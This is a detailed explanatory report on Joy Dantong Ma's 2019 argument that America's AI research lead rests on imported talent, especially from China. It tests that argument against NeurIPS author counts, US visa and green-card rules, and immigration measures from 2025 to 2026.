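# Joy Dantong Ma on US immigration policy and keeping foreign AI researchers

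## Joy Dantong Ma's writings and the US immigration rules they concern

Joy Dantong Ma is a policy researcher who argued in 2019 that the United States leads in artificial intelligence (AI) research because it attracts and keeps researchers from abroad. Many of them come from China, America's main competitor in the field. In her view, restrictive immigration policy puts that lead at risk, and the United States would do better to stay open.

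Ma worked at MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Henry Paulson, a former US Treasury secretary, founded the institute in 2011 to work on US-China relations. MacroPolo's analysts wrote about China's economy, technology and politics for business and government readers. MacroPolo (2017) listed her in a team of seven in its June 2017 launch letter, along with the think tank's founder, Damien Ma, who is easily confused with her. By 2019 she was associate director, according to MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem*. She therefore came to immigration policy from the study of China rather than from immigration law.

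MacroPolo has since closed, apparently in 2025. The website MacroPolo Archive gives the year as 2024, but MacroPolo published an article on nuclear fusion, *China's Scaling Prowess Comes For Fusion* (2025), on 28 January 2025. According to Gavekal Research's page *Damien Ma*, he ran the think tank from 2017 to 2025, which fits the "eight years" in MacroPolo's closing notice.

### Why she counted NeurIPS authors

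Nearly all of Ma's evidence comes from one leading annual AI research conference, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS until 2018). AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, so the author list of a selective one roughly shows who does leading research and where. In MacroPolo's *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open* (2019), Ma cited NeurIPS's selectivity to justify the choice. Researchers submitted more than 4,800 papers in 2018. The organisers accepted 1,011, about a fifth, and picked 30 of those for oral presentation.

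MacroPolo's analysts defined two groups. Elite researchers are those who wrote a paper chosen for oral presentation, and there were 113 of them in 2018. MacroPolo described them as roughly the top 1%, though the 30 oral presentations were about 0.6% of the 4,800 papers. Top-tier researchers are those with any accepted paper, roughly the top 20%.

One of Ma's colleagues gave a more practical reason in MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019): scientists publish leading AI research fairly openly, so talent is easier to count than most other ingredients of national strength. The colleague also conceded that NeurIPS is only one conference and that a fuller picture would need citation counts, other conferences and machine learning contests. In *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), MacroPolo's analysts defended the narrow focus, arguing that top-tier researchers are the most likely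 to make breakthroughs and find new commercial uses. This guess is reasonable, but the conference data cannot confirm it, and the method misses engineers who build important systems without publishing.

NeurIPS papers list each author's institution but not their birthplace, so Ma used the country of the first degree as a stand-in for origin. A "Chinese-origin researcher" is someone whose first degree is from a university in China. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Boston can therefore be counted as American in origin. The colleague's charts count a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution, because Microsoft has its headquarters in the United States.

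Ma called the researchers from abroad "foreign nationals", but where someone earned a first degree does not establish their nationality. Someone with a first degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing may now be on a student visa, have a green card or have become a US citizen years ago. The count therefore cannot show how many of these researchers a change in visa policy would affect.

### Her texts and remarks of 2019

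Ma summarised her argument in "The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open", an essay of 15 April 2019. The Trump administration had just issued an executive order on American leadership in AI, and commentators were asking how the country could keep its edge over China. Ma answered that it should do more of what it already did best, "importing foreign talent". Her main evidence was a comparison of where the 113 elite researchers worked with where they had taken their first degrees. More than half of those at American institutions had come from other countries, with China the largest source. She argued that the administration was undermining its own order by making work visas harder to obtain and by tightening legal immigration. If that continued, she warned, America would become a "way station" from which researchers moved on to its competitors.

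The surviving copy of the essay on MacroPolo's site has no byline, but Ma almost certainly wrote it. Axios' *Most top AI researchers in the U.S. are foreign* (2019) credited the analysis to her four days after the essay appeared, and her colleague did the same in May.

Ma also warned more sharply, in comments to Axios, that a sweeping policy change would immediately cost the country some foreign talent and send part of it straight back to China. Over a longer period, she said, young scientists would take it as a sign that "America is not open for business". A count of departures would miss this second effect, because it falls on people who have not yet applied rather than on those already in the country.

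Ma's *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving*, published by MacroPolo on 30 July 2019, examined the same flow from China's side. She had built a database of the 15,616 people who had written NeurIPS papers over ten years, and estimated from a sample how many were of Chinese origin and where they now worked. Her evidence now covered the much larger top tier of researchers rather than the elite. She found that China's output of such researchers had grown about tenfold in a decade and that about three-quarters of them worked abroad, most in the United States. Ma argued that they left because Beijing had spent its money on training more people and neglected the conditions that might make them stay. She doubted that the Chinese government's 2017 promise to lure leading scientists with special channels and competitive pay would be enough. The piece contains almost no policy advice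 for Washington, and Ma ended by leaving it to the United States to decide whether to keep these people.

Ma told MIT Technology Review that it was "very unfortunate" that talk of an AI race led people to treat the movement of scientists as a zero-sum game. She said many Chinese researchers earn a doctorate in the United States, start their careers in China and later return to America. This movement leads to joint papers and, with them, conversations about good practice that could help the two countries agree on standards for AI ethics.

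This is in tension with the April essay, in which a researcher who goes home is a gain for the competitor, and Ma did not reconcile the two. They are compatible if what matters is that researchers can move freely in both directions, because a scientist who leaves may come back, but probably only if the country is open. But a reader who cares only about winning the race will accept the April argument and ignore the rest.

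In her last known remark of 2019, published on 14 September in Axios' *Immigration policy could handicap the U.S. in the AI talent race*, she said that American companies had benefited tremendously from being able to attract people from abroad.

### Her part in the Global AI Talent Tracker

MacroPolo is best known for the Global AI Talent Tracker, a dataset on where NeurIPS authors studied and worked, and people sometimes attach Ma's name to it. The Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* (2020), the press release for the launch on 9 June 2020, names MacroPolo fellow Matt Sheehan and his co-author Ishan Banerjee, but not Ma. It describes the Tracker as building on MacroPolo's 2018 and 2019 analysis. Ma's essays and author database belong to that earlier work, so her contribution, as far as the record shows, was the groundwork for the Tracker.

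MacroPolo published *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) with the dataset. The article is often cited under Banerjee and Sheehan, but MacroPolo's own copy has no byline, so this report attributes it to the MacroPolo team. The team agreed with Ma on the main point and also calculated how many researchers America would lose if the government cancelled the visas of particular groups. Ma had warned of such losses without putting a number on them.

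### How a foreign researcher comes to stay

Ma wrote of "work visas" and "legal immigration" without describing the immigration system. US law divides foreigners into permanent "immigrants", who hold green cards, and temporary "nonimmigrants", as researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) point out in *Immigration Policy and the Global Competition for AI Talent*. A foreign student who wants a career in America has to move from temporary to permanent status, which usually takes years. The route described below existed when Ma was writing; the government has changed parts of it since 2025.

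**Student visa.** After being admitted to a university, applicants must persuade a US consular officer that they intend to go home after the degree. This is awkward for those who hope to work in the United States, because the officer can refuse the visa if not convinced. Security checks can also delay students in sensitive fields past the start of term. Students whose visas have expired may stay to finish the degree, but they generally need a new visa to return from a trip home, and so risk refusal or delay again.

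Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets foreign students work in their field for a year after graduating. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which include nearly everyone in AI, can apply for two more years. OPT has no annual cap, but graduates who spend too long without a job lose their status. It rests on regulation rather than an act of Congress, so an administration can try to narrow it without a vote. The MacroPolo team noted that suspending OPT was among the proposals under discussion in 2020.

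To stay longer, most graduates in industry need an H-1B, the main temporary work visa for skilled workers, which their employer must apply for. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year and another 20,000 for people with a master's degree or doctorate from an American university. Employers had asked for more than that every year since 2013, and in 2019 the government chose among the petitions by lottery. A researcher whose paper was selected for an oral presentation at NeurIPS had no better odds than anyone else with an American advanced degree. Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from the cap, so a new professor does not have to go through the lottery.

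Officials can also deny a petition selected in the lottery. Axios reported in September 2019, citing an analysis by the non-profit National Foundation for American Policy, that the government had denied 6% of employment-based visa claims in 2015 and was on course to deny nearly a third in 2019. This is the most concrete support from that period for Ma's complaint about work visas, although the figures cover all occupations, not just AI researchers. Some prominent scientists can use the O-1 instead of the H-1B. The O-1 is for people of extraordinary ability and has no cap.

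The H-1B visa normally runs out after six years, and workers who want to stay longer generally need a green card, which gives them permanent residence. The employer must usually show that no qualified American worker is available, and then petition for the employee. Researchers with an outstanding record can skip the labour-market test, and some can petition for themselves, but they still have to join the queue for a green card. About 140,000 employment-based green cards are available each year, some of which go to workers' spouses and children. People born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of the total, or about 9,800.

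Every country has the same cap on green cards, so India's is no higher than Iceland's. To use invented figures, suppose that workers from one country, with their families, need 20,000 green cards a year and can have 9,800. The queue then grows by 10,200 a year, and after ten years a newcomer stands behind 102,000 people, which is more than ten years' supply. Indian and Chinese applicants wait longest because far more of them apply under the same cap. Applicants from most other countries never reach their cap, and some of the places they leave unused go to the longest queues, which helps a little. The cap goes by country of birth, so changing citizenship does not help.

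Most people waiting for a green card can stay in the country, because the government renews the H-1B beyond six years for those with an approved petition. But they still depend on an employer. If they lose their job, they have about 60 days to find another sponsor, and founding a company is difficult. The per-country cap therefore directly forces out few researchers, but it makes the United States less attractive to those with options elsewhere. This is closer to the slow discouragement Ma described to Axios than to a sudden exodus.

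### The argument as five premises

Ma never set out her case formally. Step by step, it comes to this:

1. Talent is the input to AI in which the United States clearly leads China.
2. Most of that lead is imported.
3. Researchers who come to the United States tend to stay.
4. Restrictive policy would reverse the flow and help America's competitors.
5. The United States should therefore stay open, to Chinese researchers too.

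Counts of NeurIPS authors can test whether America leads in talent, imported that talent and retains it, but not whether talent is the only input in which it leads. In her essay, Ma compared talent with data, policy, companies and hardware, and simply asserted that America had no definite advantage in the other four. Her conclusion can hold without that claim, since a country may want to protect one advantage among several, but the essay's urgency depends on it.

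The prediction that the flow would reverse under tighter rules goes beyond Ma's data, which recorded what researchers did while the United States was fairly open. It assumes that visas matter a lot to researchers, even alongside salaries, laboratories and family, and that a good share of those who leave would go to China rather than to, say, Canada or Britain.

The word "open" in the recommendation can mean several things. When Axios asked for comment in September 2019, the White House pointed to a proposal to give workers a larger share of visas by cutting those for families and humanitarian cases. A government could accept everything Ma said about AI researchers and still restrict immigration as a whole. Ma also did not weigh the gains against the security concerns behind restrictions on Chinese students and scientists. Prosecutors were then pursuing some of them under the Justice Department's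 China Initiative.

In her 2019 essays and press remarks, Ma criticised tighter rules on work visas and legal immigration in general terms but proposed no detailed reform of the H-1B or the green card. A page on the MacroPolo Archive website, *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, carries a byline for Ma, Sheehan and Remco Zwetsloot and recommends automatic work authorisation for new PhDs in AI-related fields and an H-1B system that selects by wage or skill. There is no good reason to think that these recommendations are hers. The page is dated 9 June 2020, but its figures come from NeurIPS 2024, held four years later. MacroPolo also said when it closed that it would publish no new work on its site, whereas MacroPolo Archive now presents itself as an independent platform that still produces analysis.

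## Her claim that America's lead in AI research is imported

Ma's first three premises are that America leads in AI talent, that most of that lead came from abroad, and that the researchers who come tend to stay. She supported them with two counts in 2019, and both hold up fairly well for their time. Since then, China has overtaken the United States among NeurIPS authors, while America still depends on foreign researchers about as heavily as it did.

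### The April count of 113 elite researchers

For her April essay at MacroPolo, Ma looked up the 113 people who wrote the 30 oral papers at NeurIPS 2018. She found 68 of them (60%) at American institutions, four times as many as in Canada, which came second. But 29% of the 113 had taken their first degree in America. Of the 68 at American institutions, 38 had taken theirs in another country. Without those 38, America's lead over Canada would have shrunk from about 51 researchers to about 13. Most of the lead was therefore imported, though America would still have come first unless many of the 38 had gone to the same rival country.

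Ten of the 113 authors (9%) were of Chinese origin. Nine already lived in the United States and the tenth was about to start graduate school there. Axios reported that about one in four of the top researchers came from China, which is true only of the immigrants in America (9 of 38). Chinese institutions had been nearly absent at the very top the previous year too. Ma's colleague at MacroPolo cited a count by Jeffrey Ding, who found that 14% of that year's oral authors were of Chinese origin and only 1% worked at Chinese institutions.

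Her evidence that researchers stay was much weaker. Five of the ten Chinese researchers had finished graduate school, and all five had remained in America. Five people are too few to establish a rate. If the true chance of staying were only 70%, all five would stay about one time in six.

Ma also wrote that 87% of the foreign researchers in the group had started work at an American institution after their doctorates. She did not give the numbers behind this percentage, but it matches 33 out of 38, and she had found 38 foreigners at American institutions. If those 38 were her group, the figure is close to circular, because it excludes anyone who took a doctorate in America and then left.

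### The July estimate of Chinese researchers abroad

For her July essay at MacroPolo, Ma estimated that about 2,800 of the 15,616 authors in her database were of Chinese origin. About 2,050 of these worked outside China, including about 1,700 in the United States.

Her margins of error at the 95% confidence level were 10% for the first figure, 19% for the second and 23% for the third. Taken as percentages of each estimate, they give these ranges:

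- 2,500 to 3,070 researchers of Chinese origin
- 1,660 to 2,440 working outside China
- 1,320 to 2,110 working in the United States

Even the lowest figure for those abroad is more than half of the highest figure for the total, so Ma could safely say that most had left. Her claim that "well over half" had ended up in America has weaker support. Her central estimate implies 61%, but 1,320 out of 2,800 would be 47%. The sample makes an American majority likely but doesn't establish it, and "three-quarters abroad" could be 60%.

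Her colleague at MacroPolo got a similar result for the 2018 conference alone. Based on a random sample of 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames, the colleague estimated that 59% of the Chinese-origin researchers were at American institutions and 33% at Chinese ones. The share at Chinese institutions is somewhat higher than in Ma's estimate. The difference could be sampling error, or Ma's ten years of data could include more people who left when China had few good jobs in AI.

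### The larger sample of 2020

The Global AI Talent Tracker is a better test of the premises. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe its sample as 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 59% were at American institutions, 11% at Chinese ones and 10% at European ones. Among the researchers at American institutions, 31% got their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, 11% in India and 11% in Europe.

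By these figures, most of America's lead was imported. If 31% of the 59% of top-tier researchers working in America were home-educated, they made up about 18% of the world's total. America's lead over China was 48 percentage points with its foreign researchers and would have been about 7 points without them. This is better support for Ma's second premise than anything she published.

Most of the foreign researchers first came to America for graduate school, though, according to MacroPolo, so the country was mainly importing promising students and turning them into leading researchers. Some might not have reached the top tier had they stayed at home. Student visas therefore matter at least as much as the work visas Ma wrote about.

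MacroPolo found that 88% of the Chinese-origin researchers who had completed graduate studies in America were still working there, and 10% had gone back to China. A year earlier, Ma's colleague had put the share who stayed at 78%, based on 14 people. The 88% is an average over recent graduates and veterans, so a change among recent graduates might not show in it. When Sheehan and Zhuang later traced 100 of the Chinese-origin researchers in the sample, most were still in America.

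Two of the counting rules bias the results in opposite directions. Using the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin probably understates the imported share, because it misses people who immigrated before university. Ma's colleague corrected for this by using the location of the researcher's high school when that was known, but it usually isn't. Counting researchers in the country where their employer has its headquarters makes America's pool look larger, because it includes staff abroad whom the United States never had to admit.

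The MacroPolo team classified researchers by their institution's headquarters when describing the workforce of American institutions, but by physical location when reporting where Chinese-origin researchers had ended up. Combining the two sets of figures therefore mixes definitions. A difference of a few percentage points could not have reversed a lead of 59% to 11%, but it matters more now that the two countries are close.

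### China's lead in the counts for 2025

After MacroPolo closed, two teams repeated its count for NeurIPS 2025. For The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026), journalists picked 600 accepted papers at random and traced the education of their almost 4,000 authors. They found that 51% had begun their studies in China, up from 29% in 2019, while the share who had begun in America fell from about 20% to 12%. Chinese organisations employed 37% of the researchers and American ones 32%.

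Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published a larger count in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* on 23 September 2026. They found that 41% of the researchers worked in China and 34% in the United States. By their figures, 27% had worked in China and 46% in the United States in 2022. The share with a Chinese first degree had risen to 57%, and the share with an American one had fallen to 13%.

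| Count | Conference | Work in US | Work in China | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Zhuang, from the Tracker | 2019 | 59% | 11% | 29% |
| Sheehan and Zhuang and MacroPolo, from the Tracker | 2022 | 42% | 28% | 47% |
| Carnegie Endowment | 2022 | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| Carnegie Endowment | 2025 | 34% | 41% | 57% |
| The Economist | 2025 | 32% | 37% | 51% |

Damien Ma and Yang call their researchers "elite", but they counted everyone with an accepted paper, which is MacroPolo's top tier. Both new counts therefore update Joy Ma's July essay rather than her April one. MacroPolo still found the United States far ahead among the top 2% of researchers in 2022.

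Each count has a weakness that the other partly makes up for. Damien Ma and Yang covered more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the career histories came from OpenReview, the platform where researchers submit papers and enter their own details. Damien Ma and Yang processed these histories with AI tools and had people check the results. If researchers in one country fill in their profiles more carefully than those in another, the shares will be inaccurate. The Economist's random sample of papers avoids this problem, but co-authors often share an employer, so 4,000 authors of 600 papers provide less information than 4,000 people picked separately. A five-point gap is therefore not very reliable. Since the two methods agree, China has at least drawn level and has very probably moved ahead.

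The table has two different results for the same conference in 2022, most likely because they use different definitions. Counting by headquarters raises America's share and lowers China's. Leaving out students would do the same, because they make up 47% of China's active AI researchers and about 30% of the West's, according to figures from the data firm Digital Science in The Economist. Either rule could explain the gap, and it is unclear which did. China overtakes America whichever 2022 result is used, but combining the Tracker's figures for 2019 to 2022 with the Carnegie Endowment's figures after that would give the wrong speed for the change.

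### A smaller share of a much larger field

America may have more researchers even though its share has fallen. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo, and 5,823 in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment study, or 2.2 times as many. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, America's 34% in 2025 represents about 1.6 times as many people as its 46% in 2022. China's number would be about 3.3 times as large. The larger American head count is good news for someone who mainly wants American laboratories to make more discoveries, but Ma's argument was about the lead over China, and the share matters for that.

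America's pool of researchers is also about as foreign as it was in the 2019 sample. The Economist found that about 35% of the researchers at American institutions had a Chinese first degree and about as many had an American one, up from 27% and 31% in that sample. America's dependence on China in particular has therefore grown during years of political tension. Almost all the researchers working in China took their first degrees there. Researchers with a Chinese first degree make up 57% of the total, and Damien Ma and Yang found that 69% of them now work in China. They therefore account for about 39% of all researchers, while everyone working in China accounts for 41%, so only about two percentage points are people with first degrees from elsewhere.

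The Carnegie Endowment study also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures roughly match the number of sampled researchers who work in each country minus the number who took a first degree there, so they cover moves made over whole careers, not only in 2025. The same is true of the ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in America to American-origin researchers in China, which is 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. A country can therefore show a net gain for years after newcomers begin to stay away.

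### Whether conference papers measure national strength

These counts all rest on the assumption that leading researchers publish at NeurIPS, which was safer in 2018 than it is now. The Economist gives two reasons why counts based on the conference may make China look stronger than it is. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive companies, while Chinese developers more often release their models openly.

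The performance of AI models partly supports this objection. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that in March 2026 the best American model still led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%, in Arena scores, which compare the performance of language models. If author counts translated directly into capability, China should already have been ahead. But the American lead had been more than 300 points in May 2023, so on this measure too it was shrinking.

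What little outsiders know about the secretive laboratories suggests that these labs also depend on foreigners. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, although the list included marketing and design staff. According to a leaked list, half of the researchers at Meta's new "superintelligence lab" came from China. These lists support the premise that American talent is imported, but they do not show that America leads in talent, because they do not include equally good people at Chinese companies.

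Ma's first premise, that talent is where the United States clearly leads, has held up worst. By December 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang were describing access to advanced chips as a major American edge and the talent pool as the advantage at risk. Someone making her case today would have to argue that America needs foreign researchers to regain a lead, or to make up for the size of China's own pool, rather than to protect a lead it already has.

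The premise that researchers stay has weakened but still holds. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, The Economist found that 28% had returned to China by 2025, against 12% in 2019. These figures cover graduates of all foreign countries, not only the United States, and most had still not gone back. The bigger change is among researchers who never leave China, and a high stay rate does nothing to bring them to America. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that startled American competitors in January 2025, had a degree from outside China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* that researchers at the Hoover Institution and Stanford concluded that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close America's talent gap with China.

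American policy could have affected only part of this shift. Carnegie Endowment figures show that between 2022 and 2025, the Chinese-origin share of authors rose from 46% to 57%, and the proportion of Chinese-origin authors working in China rose from 57% to 69%. Each change accounts for about half of the growth in China's share. The first reflects what Chinese universities did, and no American visa rule would have stopped it. The second depends partly on how attractive and accessible America is, though Damien Ma and Yang also credit China's booming job market. If the proportion working in China had stayed at 57% and all the others had come to the United States, America would still have led in 2025, by about 41% to 34%.

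## Her claim that tighter visas would send researchers to competitors

Ma's fourth premise is a forecast. She told Axios that with tighter visas, America would immediately lose researchers already in the country and, more slowly, lose young scientists who would choose to go elsewhere. In her MacroPolo essay, she added that America would stop being their "final destination" and would push them "right back into the arms" of its competitors, including China.

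The evidence supports the direction of this forecast better than its size. Tighter rules turn some researchers away, but the effects economists have measured are moderate, and China has gained very few non-Chinese researchers.

### The scenarios of June 2020

Ma did not estimate the immediate loss. The MacroPolo team did so a year later, using the Tracker's sample from NeurIPS 2019. It calculated what would happen if the government withdrew visas from three groups and everyone affected went back to the country of their first degree:

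- **All foreign students.** America would lose more than 60% of its top-tier AI students and nearly 20% of all its top-tier researchers. China and India would receive the most.
- **Chinese students only.** America would lose 32% of its top-tier students, and China would have more than three times as many as before.
- **All Chinese-origin researchers, students or not.** America would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers, China would more than double its own number, and the American lead over China would shrink by two-thirds.

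The last scenario went well beyond the proposals then under discussion, which were to suspend OPT and ban visas for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. It is also an upper limit, because some people with a Chinese first degree are American citizens and aren't subject to visa rules.

The result depends heavily on where the researchers go. America had 59% of the sample and China 10.6%, a lead of about 48 percentage points. Losing 29% of its researchers would lower America's share by about 17 points (0.29 × 59).

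| Where those 17 points go | US share | China's share | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 59% | 11% | 48 points |
| All to China | 42% | 28% | 14 points |
| Half to China, half elsewhere | 42% | 19% | 23 points |
| None to China | 42% | 11% | 31 points |

A researcher who leaves America for China changes the gap between the two countries by two, because America has one fewer and China has one more, while a researcher who leaves for Canada changes it by only one. Half of the damage in MacroPolo's scenario therefore comes from assuming that everyone goes home.

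Sheehan and Zhuang's later follow-up gives a rough idea of how realistic that is. Of 100 Chinese researchers at American organisations in 2019, 87 were still in the United States in 2025, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. If ten in every 13 researchers in the scenario also returned to China, the lead would fall to about 18 points. But 13 people are a very small sample, and they left by choice. Researchers who were forced out might be keener to find another Western country.

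The scenarios also leave out Ma's second mechanism. They remove people already in America but don't account for students who never apply.

### Restrictions since 2025

Ma was criticising the first Trump administration. The second has gone further, although the courts have blocked one of its largest measures.

In early April 2025 the government revoked the visas of about 1,800 students and exchange visitors at 280 colleges, often without giving a reason. On 25 April it announced that it would restore their status. Wang and Turner Lee (2025), in *Trump’s immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership*, point out that this came too late for some students, who had left because they feared detention and then could not get back to finish their degrees. India and China each accounted for more than 300 of the affected students. Of the 21 lawsuits that named the student's subject, nine concerned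 computer science, data science or another technical field.

The State Department said in August 2026 that it had revoked more than 175,000 visas since January 2025, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026). That total covers all types of visas, so it is weak evidence about researchers.

The best-known measure is the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which President Trump imposed on employers by proclamation in September 2025. They had previously paid between $2,000 and $5,000. In June 2026 a federal judge, Leo Sorokin, ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee, as CBS News reported in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). He found that it was an illegal tax. An appeals court declined to suspend his ruling on 24 July, according to Raymond (2026) in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*.

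Trump nevertheless extended the proclamation on 18 September for another year. The government still could not collect the fee then, and its appeal was pending, as Singh (2026) reported in *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year*. Another court was considering the US Chamber of Commerce's separate challenge, which a lower-court judge had rejected.

Meanwhile the administration has tried another legal route. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published on 25 August, proposes a charge of $103,265 on every petition subject to the annual cap. The department says the charge would recover the costs of running the immigration system. It does not seem to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

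The proposed fee matters more for AI research than the blocked one. The blocked fee applied to workers hired from outside the United States, according to Bloomberg News' *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026). It therefore largely did not affect foreign students whom companies hire straight from American doctoral programs, which is the usual route into American AI. The proposed fee would cover those graduates too, though universities and non-profit research institutes would be exempt.

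$103,265 comes to about $17,200 a year over the six years that an H-1B normally lasts. That is a small expense for a large AI company that badly wants a researcher. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for top researchers. But a start-up hiring a new graduate who may leave after two years would probably think hard about the expense.

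### The fall in AI researchers moving to America

The most dramatic figure in Ma's favour comes from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped 89% since 2017, with the decline "accelerating 80% in the past year alone", according to Rogelberg (2026) in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*. The quoted phrase is ambiguous. It most likely means that the number fell by 80% in one year, so if 100 scholars came in 2017, about 55 came in the year before last and 11 in the last one. It could also mean that 80% of the whole decline happened in that year, which would put the earlier figure at about 82. On either reading, about half or more of the fall since 2017 happened in the last year.

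More AI researchers still enter the United States than leave, so the figure reflects a decline in arrivals. It fits Ma's warning about young scientists better than her warning about an immediate loss.

The fall in arrivals doesn't show that visa policy caused it. On the more likely reading, arrivals had already fallen by 45% before the last year, across two administrations and a pandemic. Rogelberg suggests that China's momentum in AI may have contributed. Damien Ma described the shift towards China as both a push and a pull, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). A drop of 80% in a single year is so steep that late recording of recent moves could explain part of it.

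Other signs of discouragement are milder. In 2025 the administration proposed limiting student stays to four years, which is shorter than most American doctorates, and requiring students who need longer to apply for an extension. In a survey cited by Kraus of international students who planned to take a doctorate and stay in America, 18% said they would "definitely" not have chosen the country under such a rule, and another 31% said "probably". But people often say they will stay away and then come. Some observers expected foreign enrolment to collapse in 2025, though early government data pointed to a smaller effect.

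More professionals are also returning to India, about 15,100 in 2025, up from 9,800 in 2024, according to a Straits Times report, *Trump’s H-1B crackdown is starting to drive tech talent back to India* (2026). A 44-year-old given the name Deepak went back in May 2026 after 15 years in the United States. He had found a new job after being laid off, but left because he did not want to keep fearing that another layoff would cost him the right to stay. A consultant who helps such families told the newspaper that many had planned to put up with the visa rules until layoffs forced them out. The effects of layoffs and visa rules are hard to separate, since a layoff is far more dangerous to someone whose visa depends on the job. These returnees are technology workers in general, and few are likely to be NeurIPS authors.

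It is too early to test Ma's claim with the NeurIPS counts. Researchers submitted papers for the 2025 conference in May 2025, four months before the H-1B fee, and most of those working in America had moved there long before. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports the same caution from experts. Ma's second mechanism could therefore already be operating without affecting the author counts.

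### Studies that isolate a visa barrier

Economists have better evidence from older rule changes that affected only some foreigners. In October 2005, the per-country cap on green cards suddenly created queues of several years for Chinese and Indian applicants with doctorates. Diethorn (2023), in *Green Card Quotas and the Misallocation of Talent*, compared science and engineering doctorates who faced these queues with those who did not, before and after the change. If the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, the difference that emerged between them is the effect of the queue.

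The queue made those who worked in American industry 42% less likely to work at a start-up in their first ten years, a drop of 7.2 percentage points, from roughly 17% to 10%. This is because a start-up may well close before the green card arrives, and in those years the employee had to begin again with a new sponsor. The effect came mainly from Chinese graduates. Indians did not avoid start-ups, but they increasingly sought permanent residence in Canada or tried to qualify for a faster category of green card.

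This shows that a barrier can do damage without driving anyone out of the country. Ma would have counted a researcher affected this way as retained.

On departures, Diethorn cites a 2020 study by Kahn and MacGarvie, who found that Chinese doctoral graduates became 2.1 percentage points less likely to stay in America for each year of delay they expected. Indian graduates were 10.6 points less likely to stay if they expected to wait at least 5.5 years, but did not react to shorter delays. If 88 of 100 Chinese graduates would have stayed without a queue, a five-year wait would reduce that to about 77.

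The same literature supports Ma's argument about signals. After the government sharply reduced the number of H-1B visas in fiscal year 2004, foreign enrolment at American universities fell by 10%, and another study found that the quality of prospective undergraduates fell as well. These students were considering their chances of getting a work visa later, as Ma said young scientists would. Conversely, when the government extended OPT for science graduates in 2008, more of them stayed.

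These studies cover either science and engineering as a whole or all foreign students, and AI researchers may differ. AI researchers have more offers from abroad, which makes it easier to leave, but their American salaries are also unusually high. Still, the studies make it hard to attribute anything like an 89% fall to visa rules alone. The barriers they examined lowered enrolment and the chance of staying by about a tenth, though none was as severe as the combined measures of 2025 and 2026.

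### The case for restriction

Ma treated openness as a pure gain, but supporters of tighter rules say it may hurt American workers who compete for the same jobs. An employer who can hire from abroad has less reason to raise pay, and an H-1B worker who needs the employer's sponsorship is in a weak position to ask for more. Research on green cards partly supports this argument. Workers change jobs more often as soon as they get permanent residence, which suggests that the wait had kept them in their jobs. The administration says it wants to protect American jobs, and in September 2026 it ordered closer scrutiny of H-1B applications where American workers might be laid off, according to Kulkarni (2026), in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year*.

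One common reply is that there are not enough Americans to fill the jobs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain that demand for AI workers in America would reach 1.3 million by 2027, with only 645,000 people to meet it. On this basis, its *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?* calls worries about jobs "unfounded". The forecast is not enough to show that, because it covers AI jobs in general rather than researchers, and it is hard to reconcile with the recent layoffs at technology companies. A shortage would also normally push wages up, and critics object that bringing in foreign workers to fill it holds wages down.

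Kraus's better answer is to admit that the country may have to choose between a stronger AI industry and a larger share of AI jobs for Americans. Keeping a foreigner out also doesn't guarantee that an American gets the job. When H-1B visas became scarcer in 2004, American multinationals hired more people at their foreign subsidiaries, particularly in Canada, India and China. The wage complaint is weakest for the people Ma wrote about, since employers don't hire leading AI researchers to save money. If dependence on an employer holds pay down, faster green cards would help more than fewer visas.

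America could train more of its own researchers, as others argue it should. Only 18% of top-tier researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree there. But training takes years, and foreigners make up 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields, according to Wang and Turner Lee. Sending them away would empty laboratories long before enough Americans were ready. The country can also train Americans while admitting foreigners. ITIF recommends both a special H-1B category for AI researchers and five-year grants for university research that would draw in more students. The administration has been trying to cut federal support for science, which undermines the case for relying on home-grown talent.

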